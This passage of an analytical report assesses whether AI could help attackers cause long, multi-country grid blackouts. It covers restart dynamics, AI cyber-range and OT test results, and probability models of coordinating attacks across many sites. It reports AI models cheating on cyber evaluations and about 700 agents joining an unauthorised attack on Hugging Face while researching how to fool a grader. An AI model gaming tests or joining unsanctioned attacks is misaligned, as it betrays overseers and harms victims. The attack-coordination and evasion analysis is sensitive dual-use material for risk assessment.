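With 60 percent of supply intact, 100 million people would lose 6.7 billion person-hours of power in a week. Rationing would have to last two and a half weeks to reach GovAI's 16.8 billion. An attacker who relied on damage alone would therefore have to do proportionally more damage than months of missile strikes did, or hit parts of the grid that operators could not route power around.

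The other pathway doesn't require permanent damage, but attackers have to keep stopping people from restarting the grid. Russian hackers attempted something like this on a smaller scale in April 2022, when they attacked Ukraine's grid with software designed partly to hinder the restoration of power. Johansmeyer writes that they intended to cut off power to 2 million people, and that the attack failed. He calls it a near miss, but he thinks the outage would probably not have lasted a week even if the attack had succeeded.

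A simple model shows how hard it is to sustain a blackout. Suppose that each attempt to restart the grid takes *r* hours, and the attackers spoil it with probability *q*. The average time without power is

$$T = \frac{r}{1-q}$$

If a restart takes 17 hours, as it did in Iberia, attackers would have to spoil about nine attempts in ten (*q* ≈ 0.9) for the average outage to last a week. After the first spoiled attempt, the operators would know that somebody was interfering and could start disconnecting computers, so *q* should fall with each attempt. But repeated failures can also damage equipment and exhaust the staff, which increases *r*. In March 2019, most of Venezuela lost power, and some areas went without it for about a week as several attempts to restart the badly maintained grid failed. The government blamed a cyberattack but published no convincing evidence of one.

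Attackers could also combine the pathways by destroying a few of the machines that operators need for a restart. Each restart attempt would then take longer, and this would require far less destruction than causing the shortage directly.

### Why coordination is the limit

On either pathway, attackers need to break into many networks, understand the machinery at each site, predict how the grid will respond, strike at the right moment, and keep attacking while defenders try to stop them. GovAI considers the limiting factor to be coordinating all this across dozens to hundreds of targets, rather than any single technical step.

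Attackers' capacity can matter more than technical perfection. Suppose an attack needs 50 sites to fail together and each attempt works 90 percent of the time. If the attackers prepare exactly 50 sites, the chance that all of them fail is 0.5 percent. If they prepare 60, the chance that at least 50 fail is 97 percent. They could reach the same chance by making every attempt more reliable or by having enough people to prepare the ten extra sites.

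Real sites are not interchangeable. *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts more than 7,300 US power plants and 600,000 miles of high-voltage lines, and treats the system's size and fragmented regulation as weaknesses. They do make it harder to defend every site, but they also make it harder to black out a third of the country, because attackers would face different owners, equipment and staff at each target and more chances of discovery. The attackers would also need to know which combinations of sites matter, and that changes with the weather, the time of day and which equipment is out for maintenance.

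Small-scale generation could make the attacker's task even harder. *Surfing the Wave* (2025), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, argues that solar panels, batteries and dispersed control systems could multiply the number of targets an attacker has to disrupt. This works only if the targets are really separate, and the Polish wind and solar farms were not, because they shared a few models of controller. The laboratory also notes that companies called aggregators are starting to control many small power sources together, and a hacker who broke into one aggregator might reach every source it controls.

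*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse (2025)* models a much smaller attack, in which one of the world's leading hacking institutions sabotages a large part of the US grid and about 1 million customers lose power. GovAI's scenario affects about 40 times as many people. However, the attackers in the smaller scenario limit the damage on purpose, to avoid giving the United States a clear reason to retaliate, so the 1 million figure is not an estimate of the most they could do.

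If GovAI is right about the constraint, an AI system that excels at one step, such as finding flaws in controllers, adds less danger than its test score might suggest. A system that can plan and manage a project across a hundred sites would add more, even if it were only moderately good at each step.

### The wait for a transformer

Large power transformers raise and lower the voltage between power stations, transmission lines and local networks. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers usually build them to order. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which found that US buyers wait an average of 128 weeks for one, and 144 weeks for the largest units, which connect power stations to the grid.

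The waits may have grown since that 2025 survey. *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* (Seattle DJC, 2026) reports that an order can now take more than three years. *Transformer shortages are straining America’s power grid* (Dunlop, 2026) cites analysts who put the longest waits at four years. Repairs can also be slow, because some parts are scarce. *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (Patel, 2026) reports two-year waits for bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current through a transformer's casing.

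Demand for large transformers has grown faster than factories can supply them. Dunlop, who runs a company in the industry, cites a 274 percent rise between 2019 and 2025 in demand for the transformers that connect power stations to the grid. According to 赵's article on a Chinese financial news site, *美国电网设备短缺加剧，变压器交货周期创历史新高*, the United States imports about 80 percent of its large power transformers and has only one domestic producer of the special steel for their cores. New factories should start production around 2028.

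A blackout need not last the 128 weeks it can take to get a new transformer. Most of that wait is time in a queue, and a government could move damaged utilities to the front or give them units meant for new data centres. Operators can often route power around a missing transformer. Utilities also keep spares and lend them to one another, and the National Academies' *The Future of Electric Power in the United States* (2021) notes that the industry has increased its reserves of high-voltage transformers. Moving and installing such heavy equipment can still take weeks.

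The wait for new transformers matters once an attacker has destroyed more than the spares can replace. The grid would then probably come back in part, with months or years of rationing where capacity was short. If several countries lost transformers at once, they would compete for the output of the same few factories, and neighbours that would normally lend spares might need them at home.

### Restarting a grid that nobody trusts

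A black start can be slow even without sabotage, as Portugal's was in 2025 until Spain could send it power. A region in the middle of a much larger blackout might have no neighbouring grid to draw power from for days. Operators would then have to restart the region as separate islands, each using its own power stations, and in some areas demand far exceeds local generation. Johns Hopkins APL's *Weathering the Storm* (2026), on splitting the grid into islands in an emergency, includes load shedding for islands with too little generation. People in those areas could be without power for much of the day even after a successful restart.

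Restarting the grid also depends on the batteries that substations use to run relays and breakers without grid power. These batteries typically last only hours. If the restart takes longer than that, crews have to bring generators to the substations before they can reconnect them, which slows the recovery further.

After a cyberattack, operators can't assume, as they usually can after an accident, that their screens show the real state of the grid or that the relay settings are unchanged. Reconnecting a transformer without working protection risks destroying it, so cautious engineers may keep undamaged equipment switched off until they have checked it. This could explain why the power stays off for days in the Lloyd's scenario even though 93 percent of the generators are intact.

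Operators can restore power before finishing an investigation, either by reinstalling software from clean copies or by disconnecting the computers and working by hand. But John Strand, who owns a security company, warns that many old control systems are difficult to replace, and that companies cannot isolate some of them from the rest of the network without serious operational problems. His comments on a November 2026 report by the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, appear in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026).

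The coalition's report cites a SANS survey in which only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The survey also covered industries other than electricity, and an organisation that can't fully sustain manual operation may still manage most of it. Two days of manual operation would also have been more than enough for any of the Ukrainian attacks with a published duration, or for the Iberian restart. But it would not be enough for a week-long campaign in which hackers kept regaining access to the computers. Organisations that ran out of trained staff on the third day would have to choose between shutting down and reconnecting systems they did not trust.

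### Telephones and fuel

Manual operation of a whole grid depends on people at many sites talking to each other. Control room operators have to know that a power station is ready before they connect customers. Many utilities have their own radio and telephone networks, but both these and the public networks need backup power. Mobile masts often have batteries for only a few hours, while larger telephone exchanges have diesel generators that can run until their fuel is gone.

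CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* recommends an operations centre where officials can work together in person, and calls face-to-face communication vital to coordination. The centre would help with national decisions, but it couldn't replace telephone lines to several hundred substations.

Diesel deliveries also depend on electricity, because fuel depots and filling stations need it to run their pumps. Some gas pipelines use electric compressors, so gas-fired power stations may lack fuel when operators want to restart them. Water companies need electricity for pumping, and the crews who repair the grid need water, food and petrol. Priority deliveries can keep essential sites running for a while if someone has identified those sites in advance and has a way to reach them.

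Backup power lasts perhaps one to three days, depending on the site. If operators restore power to telephone exchanges, fuel depots and pumping stations within that time, recovery gets easier as it goes on; otherwise they lose the means of coordinating the restart. The length of a blackout may therefore not rise steadily with the strength of the attack. Delaying the restart from 17 hours to 30 might cause little more than a longer version of the Iberian blackout, but delaying it to four days could leave operators with a much harder restart than they first faced.

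## What can AI systems do against industrial control systems today?

Nobody has published a test in which an AI system tries to black out a region and keep the power off. Testers have measured separate parts of such an attack, such as getting through an office network, reaching the controllers, making a machine move or drawing up a plan. For the 2015 attack in Ukraine, Sandworm needed about five months to reach the control systems and another fourteen months to learn to use them. The strongest AI results so far are on the kind of work done in the first stage, reaching the control systems.

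### The first two AISI ranges

Many of the most detailed measurements come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, sometimes before their release. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's office network. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that this would take people about 20 hours.

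Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026. It completed 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

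In a long chain of steps, small gains in reliability have large effects. If every step succeeded independently with the same probability *s*, the chance of finishing would be

$$P = s^{32}$$

Finishing 3 attempts in 10 then corresponds to *s* = 96.3 percent, and finishing 6 in 10 to 98.4 percent. So a model that makes about half as many mistakes per step finishes twice as often. At 98.4 percent, an attack with 64 steps would still fail about two times in three. These estimates are rough because real steps vary in difficulty, and with only ten attempts, the true success rate behind 6 out of 10 could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent.

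AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, contains operational technology (OT). Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete the range in April, but it got stuck in the IT sections, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack OT. In May, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. It had to get through both the IT and industrial sections on its own.

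Neither range had anyone defending it. AISI notes that they also lacked security tools that real networks often have, and that the models faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

AISI also measures the longest task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with 80 percent reliability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, could complete tasks of about 16 minutes. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was succeeding on every attempt at all six of the tasks that take experts eight hours or more. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours would have taken almost two years at the pace AISI estimated in February, but it took less than eight months. Sonnet 4.5 may not have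 been the best hacking model of its time, in which case this comparison overstates the jump. The tasks test general skills such as finding flaws in software, not knowledge of power stations.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It simulates the office and research network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with power stations, and the published descriptions mention no OT. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted way in.

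Two OpenAI models broke into the Zero Energy range, AISI announced on 1 December (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Constantin (*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

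The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in twelve runs suggest a true success rate of at least about 74 percent on this range, a far more reliable performance than in May. The models formed hypotheses about the systems they met, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges.

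*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarises the caveats in AISI's technical report. The range had automated protection on its computers, but no security team or AI to respond to an intrusion. AISI had turned off one of Windows' stronger protections because it did not work well inside the simulation. The network was small and had no real users. It also kept everything on the company's own premises, which is unusual today.

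A mistake in the router's configuration also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, because they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world. That made the range easier but not necessarily less realistic, since CERT Polska traced the break-in at the smaller Polish CHP plant partly to a configuration mistake. In other respects the results may be too low, since AISI thinks a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could improve them.

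AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so ordinary users of the public versions probably wouldn't get the same help. An attacker would have to get around the safeguards, steal a model, or wait for open-weight models to catch up, which AISI found were some months behind. OpenAI rates both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber capability under its own safety rules, and Constantin reports that AISI considers its test results consistent with that rating.

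| Range | What it simulates | OT? | Defences | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | small company's office network | no | no active defenders or security tools | 6 of 10 (Mythos Preview, May 2026) |
| Cooling Tower | industrial site | yes | no active defenders or security tools | 3 of 10 (Mythos Preview, May 2026) |
| Zero Energy | research company's hardened network | no | automated protection, but nobody responding | 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |

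None of the three ranges tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra could reliably take over a well-protected power station. The most reliable result came from a network without OT, and the network used for the OT result had no defences. The model may be able to do it, but combining these two results would not show that.

Counts of completed runs can also overstate a model's ability if the model takes a shortcut that exists only in the test. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A success rate is therefore more reliable when someone has checked how the model achieved it.

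### Avoiding detection

Monitoring matters a great deal in an attack on a grid, because each site the attackers enter raises the chance that they are discovered. The evidence that AI systems can stay hidden is weaker than the evidence that they can break in.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on several kinds of short exercise. The newer model scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks, up from 94, and 100 percent on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85. On evasion it scored 52 percent, against 51 for the older model. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra solved every run that finished and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none, but better evasion probably does not explain that difference.

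The 52 percent score on exercises suggests that the ability to break in can improve quickly while the ability to remain unnoticed stays the same. If so, AI would speed up each intrusion more than it would increase the number of sites an attacker could secretly hold. The score does not give the chance of escaping notice at a real utility.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's finding that the same model solved Zero Energy, a range AISI calls hardened. The two testers may mean different things by "hardened", and AISI's range had one strong protection turned off and a faulty router.

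*AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), an academic benchmark, found that AI systems could complete a fair share of realistic attack tasks but were far from reliable over a whole attack. Their results varied widely from run to run, and they left warning signs when defences were active. The Zero Energy results supersede the finding about reliability, at least for the best models. They don't settle the finding about warning signs, because nobody was there to respond to them.

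Paul Shaver, who leads work on OT at the security company Armadin, thinks AI agents can already explore a network and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily triggering alerts (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*). Exploring a network undetected is easier than attacking it undetected, though, because exploration changes very little.

### Operating real equipment

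In October 2026, Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, published tests in which AI models attacked physical operational technology (OT) equipment in an isolated laboratory. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the models met all eight of the company's goals, and that one of them, moving a robot arm, took only minutes.

Press accounts differ slightly on what the fastest time covers. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) gives just over 16 minutes for getting from a compromised machine at the edge of the network to the industrial control network. *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) seems to include manipulating the equipment in that time. In both accounts, the models crossed from the edge of a network into OT, a step that took Sandworm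 months in Ukraine. Sandworm may have spent much of that time waiting and staying hidden, which a laboratory test does not require.

Townsend also reports that the models had not seen these industrial systems before and adapted when something blocked them. This finding is the most relevant to grids because it suggests that a model can learn to operate some equipment much faster than Sandworm did.

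Eight out of eight is a count of goals achieved, not a success rate over repeated attempts like AISI's. A robot arm is also an easier target than a grid, because the attacker succeeds when the arm moves and no other arm takes over its work. In a grid run to the N-1 criterion, power takes another path when a breaker opens, and customers may notice nothing.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the result. According to the trade site ExecutiveBiz, the company released an earlier report on AI attacks alongside a new product that uses decoys to draw attacking AI agents away from real systems. It has also called for enforceable deadlines for critical infrastructure operators to show they are ready for such attacks. This doesn't make the tests wrong, but a company that sells protection has little reason to choose goals its models would fail to reach.

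In an experiment published in September 2026, researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, from one model of controller to work on another from the same manufacturer. *Experiment* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the work took hours, cost hundreds of dollars and ended with the controller unusable. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes a report with a similar conclusion, that Claude could help hackers plan attacks on controllers used by water utilities and other industries.

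How bad the Forescout result is depends on what an attacker wants. For the hackers in Poland, a dead controller would have been a success, but an attacker who wants to open breakers on command needs the device to keep working. Learning by trial and error would also destroy equipment, perhaps one controller for each serious mistake. An attacker could afford to lose cheap controllers this way, but not large transformers.

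The experiment does show how AI could weaken the protection that grids get from using many different models of controller. If each model needs its own exploit, an attacker who has learned one still has to start again on the next. Using AI to adapt the exploit would cost only a few hundred dollars per model, provided that the adapted version works. Forescout sells software that finds and monitors the devices on a network, including industrial ones, so it too gains when customers worry about their controllers.

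There was earlier evidence that AI can handle industrial material. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025) describes an AI agent that ranked in the top ten of more than 1,000 teams in a 48-hour contest on industrial control security. The authors' company makes the agent. Contests of this kind consist largely of puzzles, such as analysing malicious software or recorded network traffic, and the skills they test are as useful to defenders as to attackers.

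### Plans for industrial attacks

Frenos, which sells software for assessing the security of industrial networks, tested how well AI models plan attacks. In October 2026 it published results from nearly 17,000 tests of ten models. In 2,520 of these tests, the model tried to construct a complete attack plan. The models received information about possible targets and had to work out the steps to a given objective, but nobody carried out the plans.

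Sabin reports that three of the ten models succeeded in roughly 90 percent of attempts. Three others, which Frenos considered frontier models, succeeded in 17.9 to 31.9 percent. The strongest foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2 percent of attempts, compared with 5.2 percent for the strongest American open-weight model.

If Frenos divided the 2,520 attempts equally, each model had 252, and chance would move a score by no more than about six percentage points. The gaps are therefore real, but their cause is unclear because a model that refuses to plan an attack scores as badly as one that doesn't know how. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't check which explanation fits. Its co-founder, Harry Thomas, said the setup was relatively simple and a better one could have improved the results.

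The main limit of the tests is that Frenos gave the models a description of the target. A real attacker has to collect that information, and it can be out of date or wrong. A plan might look complete on paper even if it is based on a mistake like Sandworm's misunderstanding of relay addresses in 2016.

Still, planning matters for a large blackout, even though it is far removed from real equipment, because coordination, which GovAI considers the main constraint, starts with good plans. A model that plans well for one site would reduce the work at every site, although Frenos did not test whether any model could combine the plans for different sites.

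### Hackers who already use AI against controllers

Some hackers are already using AI against industrial equipment outside the laboratory. On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in the United States. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes how the hackers disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools and aimed them at poorly protected, internet-accessible controllers. The six sectors that the hackers target most include energy, water, chemicals and manufacturing.

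The agencies say the hackers were doing reconnaissance and developing their capabilities by reading data from controllers, trying out changes, and refining their scripts for particular controller models. The agencies judge that the hackers are probably preparing to disrupt critical infrastructure later, but the advisory doesn't report that they have caused a blackout or any other disruption.

According to the agencies, AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time that hackers need to write working scripts of this kind. The flaws were already known, and the remedies are mostly familiar: taking controllers off the internet, installing updates and restricting access. This limits the threat to sites that neglect these measures. An attacker who finds hundreds of such sites could do a lot of local damage, but those sites would not necessarily be the ones that matter to the grid.

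An unidentified attacker also used commercial AI models in an intrusion at the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. The utility was one of nine Mexican government organisations the attacker targeted between December 2025 and February 2026. TeckNexus' *AI-Assisted OT Attacks* reports that Dragos, which examined the industrial side of the case, confirmed that AI was used against operational technology (OT).

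Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. The agency added that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. It said AI made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper to run, but let the attackers do nothing that a typical attacker could not already do. The attacks hit organisations in many sectors, so they are better evidence of attackers' habits than of the danger to grids.

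NCSC's *Cyber chief* announcement in November predicted AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. After the Zero Energy result, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argued that the pace of progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation. However, anything from a disabled water pump to a national blackout would fulfil the November prediction.

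### From working controllers to a blackout

The best AI systems can enter a network and move through it without human help, at least when no defenders are responding. There is also evidence, mostly from companies with a commercial interest in the results, that they can cross into operational technology (OT) networks and operate equipment there. No published test shows an AI system causing a timed and sustained effect on a real grid, or even on a realistic simulation of one with operators trying to stop it.

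Part of the gap is knowledge of the machinery. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) covers research in which the security company Kaspersky called many recent attempts on industrial systems "timid, lazy, or clumsy". In one case, hackers locked operators out of an Israeli food plant's central controller by changing its password, which requires no understanding of how the plant works. The article concludes that attackers who reach the machinery differ mainly in whether they understand it well enough to break it. AI could supply much of that understanding, and the Booz Allen tests suggest that it is starting to do so.

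I would not rely on attackers' ignorance to protect a single machine for much longer. Predicting how a whole grid and its operators will respond is harder.

The method the Astra models used to succeed on Zero Energy may not work well on a live grid. They experimented for hours, and when an experiment failed they lost only time. Switching equipment on a live grid as an experiment would alert the operators, and the attackers might lose access at that site and others. Careless exploration can also have visible effects, since industrial systems are sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands. Sabin notes that an unsuccessful attack could therefore disrupt essential operations by accident. Such accidents might stop a plant, but they would also reveal the intruder before a coordinated attack was ready.

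Denaburg, who manages cybersecurity programmes at the American Public Power Association, expects AI-assisted attacks at their current level to be noisy or to fail more often than they damage the physical grid. His association represents utilities, which have an interest in sounding calm, and AI models have been improving quickly. But his expectation fits the Forescout experiment, in which the AI got its code onto a new controller and then broke it.

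Attackers could avoid some of these problems by practising away from the target. An AI system that tested its assumptions on the same model of relay might well have found Sandworm's 2016 mistake before the attack. To practise an attack on the whole grid, they would need a simulation with accurate data on lines, generators and relay settings, and those data are harder to get than a relay.

Practice would help attackers least with keeping the power off, because they would have to disrupt repeated restarts while operators worked to stop them. None of AISI's three ranges included anyone trying to remove the intruder.

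If AI had cut the five months Sandworm spent getting into Ukrainian control systems to one day, the preparation would still have taken about fourteen months. If it had also cut the time spent learning the systems by nine-tenths, the total would have been about six weeks. The first reduction looks plausible for a poorly monitored network, given the results on Zero Energy. The second depends on whether AI systems can do in a substation what they did with a robot arm in a laboratory.

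## Could AI let one attacker strike many grids in several countries at once?

An attacker who can prepare a grid attack in six weeks instead of nineteen months could spend the time saved on more targets. Sandworm took nineteen months to prepare its attack on three Ukrainian distributors. A team working at that pace, three utilities at a time, would take about 26 years to prepare 50, and would lose its access to the first ones long before it finished the last. With AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision), an attacker can work on many targets at once by running as many copies as they can pay for.

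### The scale argument

The argument that AI makes simultaneous outages more likely assumes that skilled labour limits how many sites people can attack at once, and that AI agents can supply that labour. If both are true, an attacker who could once manage a few sites could manage dozens or hundreds.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, has applied this reasoning to wastewater plants, according to the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Each plant serves too few people to be worth breaking into by hand, and attacking them all this way would take too long. AI can automate much of the searching and breaking in, which makes large numbers of small attacks worthwhile.

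For grids, the first premise fits GovAI's view that coordination across many targets is the main constraint. The second premise has good support for the break-in stage. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range cost $168, so 50 runs would cost about $8,400, and an attacker could run them in parallel. Even if real networks cost a hundred times as much, the total would be under $1 million. But this would only get the attacker into 50 office networks, and they would still have to reach and understand the equipment behind them.

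Some evidence also suggests that agents can organise themselves. According to the Center for AI Safety, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack had eight workstreams. In the agents' related research on how to fool an automated grading system, one agent assigned tasks to others to avoid duplication, though agents sometimes got in each other's way. However, the attack had only one target. Preparing attacks on 50 utilities and holding them ready for the same moment is harder to manage.

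The measured gains among real attackers are smaller. The newsletter cites a Bloomberg report from August that Chinese state-sponsored hackers who use AI can launch more than twice as many attacks as before. Going from three utilities to 50 would take a seventeenfold increase. The Bloomberg figure also covers cyberattacks in general, most of which are much easier than attacking a substation.

### The attacks on American water systems

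In late July 2026, hackers tampered with controllers at water utilities across the United States. CISA (2026) reported that the hackers locked operators out of the controllers, and that some utilities issued boil-water notices or switched to manual operation for a sustained period. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) adds that some systems lost pressure or flooded.

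CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed systems that hackers targeted in July. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that the attacks reached at least 12 states, including 30 community systems in Minnesota, and that CISA considered none of the disruption significant. The United States has 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. Even if every targeted system belonged to a different utility, the hackers targeted about one utility in 1,500 and did not disrupt all of those.

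The targets were unusually easy to attack because their controllers were reachable from the internet, often through cellular modems that the utility or a contractor had installed. The FBI and EPA noticed that outside companies had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, which could let an attacker use the same method against each company's other customers. The Jerusalem Post's *US water sector hack raises concerns over Iran-linked cyberattacks* describes a data breach at Micro-Comm, a supplier to the sector, which advised its customers to change their passwords. The FBI told Micro-Comm that the hackers were opportunists who had not singled it out. Stolen supplier records could still help an attacker target many utilities at once.

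Nobody has shown publicly that AI played a part in the July attacks. CISA, the FBI and the EPA did not mention AI in their alerts that month. The warning about AI-generated scripts came in August and concerned Siemens controllers, while the FBI had seen the July water attacks only on Rockwell controllers. Michael Garcia, a former CISA official, said he had not previously seen the agency report AI scripts aimed at operational technology, according to CyberScoop's *AI-fueled attacks pose ‘active threat’ to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn*.

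The water attacks and the AI-generated scripts could still be connected. Federal agencies said in July that hackers affiliated with Iran were targeting controllers from several manufacturers, including Siemens (The Record, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The US government has blamed Iran for the water attacks but has not said who was responsible for the scripts.

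The most detailed account of the hackers' methods, Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), suggests that people did most of the work. Unit 42 is the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and its report covers a group that US agencies have tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to IntelFusions' summary of the findings, *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), the group spent 18 months building up a fleet of rented servers, loaded them with commercial engineering software, and then changed the controllers' logic by hand. The hackers may have used AI to read manuals or write code, but the attack still relied on skilled labour.

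The July attacks therefore weaken the scale argument's first premise for easy targets. People reached about a hundred systems in a month, apparently without much help from AI, because the systems were exposed and set up alike. The most important grid sites are usually better protected, so labour probably does limit attacks on them. A grid attacker also needs the failures to combine, whereas each water system's failure is a local problem. Losing a hundred substations at once could black out a region or barely affect it, depending on which ones fail.

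The group may already have disrupted infrastructure in two countries at around the same time, though only locally in each. Unit 42 found that it had targeted the British energy sector as well as American water utilities, according to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026). Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin he had medium confidence that the same hackers were behind the water attacks and the four-day shutdown of the British power plant.

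### Different equipment and no rehearsal

John Gallagher, a vice president at the security company Viakoo, told SecureWorld that a successful attack on one small water utility does not threaten the wider public, because water systems are dispersed and use varied equipment. Grids have some of the same protection, because controllers, software and wiring differ between substations.

Differences between manufacturers are becoming less of an obstacle to attackers. ThreatRoundup reports that the Iranian-linked group added tools for another type of industrial system to one of its servers every month from March to June 2026. Forescout's experiment with Claude suggests that adapting an attack to a different controller can take only hours. A mixture of brands might now delay a capable attacker by weeks.

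Differences in how each site is set up probably protect grids more than differences in equipment do. Two substations can use identical controllers and still differ in which breaker supplies a city and which only isolates a spare line. An AI agent can't learn this from the manufacturer's manual, so it has to find the utility's own diagrams, which may be out of date, or watch the site in operation.

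The attacker also cannot rehearse on a live grid, so the attack itself is the first full trial. Copies of one AI model may be more likely than separate human teams to make the same mistake, such as misreading the same setting. If every copy repeated Sandworm's 2016 mistake about relay addresses, the attempt to disable the relays would fail at every site that used them.

To strike many grids at once, an attacker has to stay hidden in the sites that are ready first while still working on the last. Discovery at one site can alert all the others. In July, the FBI and the EPA published their alert three days after the first date covered by their count of reports. But a warning does not end an attacker's access unless somebody acts on it. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* notes that federal agencies had first warned of Iranian attacks on these kinds of controllers in April.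 Many utilities still had theirs exposed in July.

### Forty sites out of fifty

Suppose that an attacker prepares 50 sites, and that at least 40 have to fail together to start a wide blackout. If the attack works at each site with probability *s*, independently of the others, the chance of reaching 40 is

$$P = \sum_{k=40}^{50} \binom{50}{k}\, s^k (1-s)^{50-k}$$

| Chance of success at each site | Chance that at least 40 of 50 fail |
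|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 84,000 |
| 60% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 8% |
| 80% | 58% |
| 90% | 99% |

Raising an attacker's success rate at each site from 50 to 90 percent raises the chance that the whole attack succeeds from almost zero to almost certain. At 50 percent, even a thousand complete attempts would give a total chance of only about 1.2 percent, and defenders would intervene before an attacker could make that many.

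Preparing more sites makes it likelier that enough of them will fail, but also that somebody will notice the operation. If the attack has a 50 percent chance of working at each of 100 sites, the chance that at least 40 fail is 98 percent, which is enough only if any 40 will do. If each site has a 1 percent chance of exposing the whole operation, an attacker preparing 50 sites stays undetected 61 percent of the time, and one preparing 100 sites only 37 percent. With both risks included, the attacker with 50 reliable sites succeeds about 60 percent of the time and the one with 100 unreliable sites about 36 percent. In this comparison, greater reliability helps the attacker more than extra sites do, and AI systems became much more reliable in AISI's tests during 2026.

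All of this assumes that the outcome at each site is independent of the others. Suppose instead that all 50 sites have the same controller with the same flaw, so the attack works either everywhere or nowhere. An attacker with a 50 percent chance at each site then has a 50 percent chance overall, instead of 1 in 84,000. For an attacker with a 90 percent chance at each site, the shared flaw lowers the overall chance slightly, from 99 to 90 percent. Shared weaknesses thus matter most to attackers who are not very reliable, who are probably more numerous.

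### Two grids and one cause

The same reasoning applies to whole countries. Suppose two grids each have a 1 percent chance of a long outage in any year. If the causes are unrelated, both would fail in the same year once in 10,000 years (0.01 × 0.01). If each outage lasted a week, the two would overlap only about once in 260,000 years.

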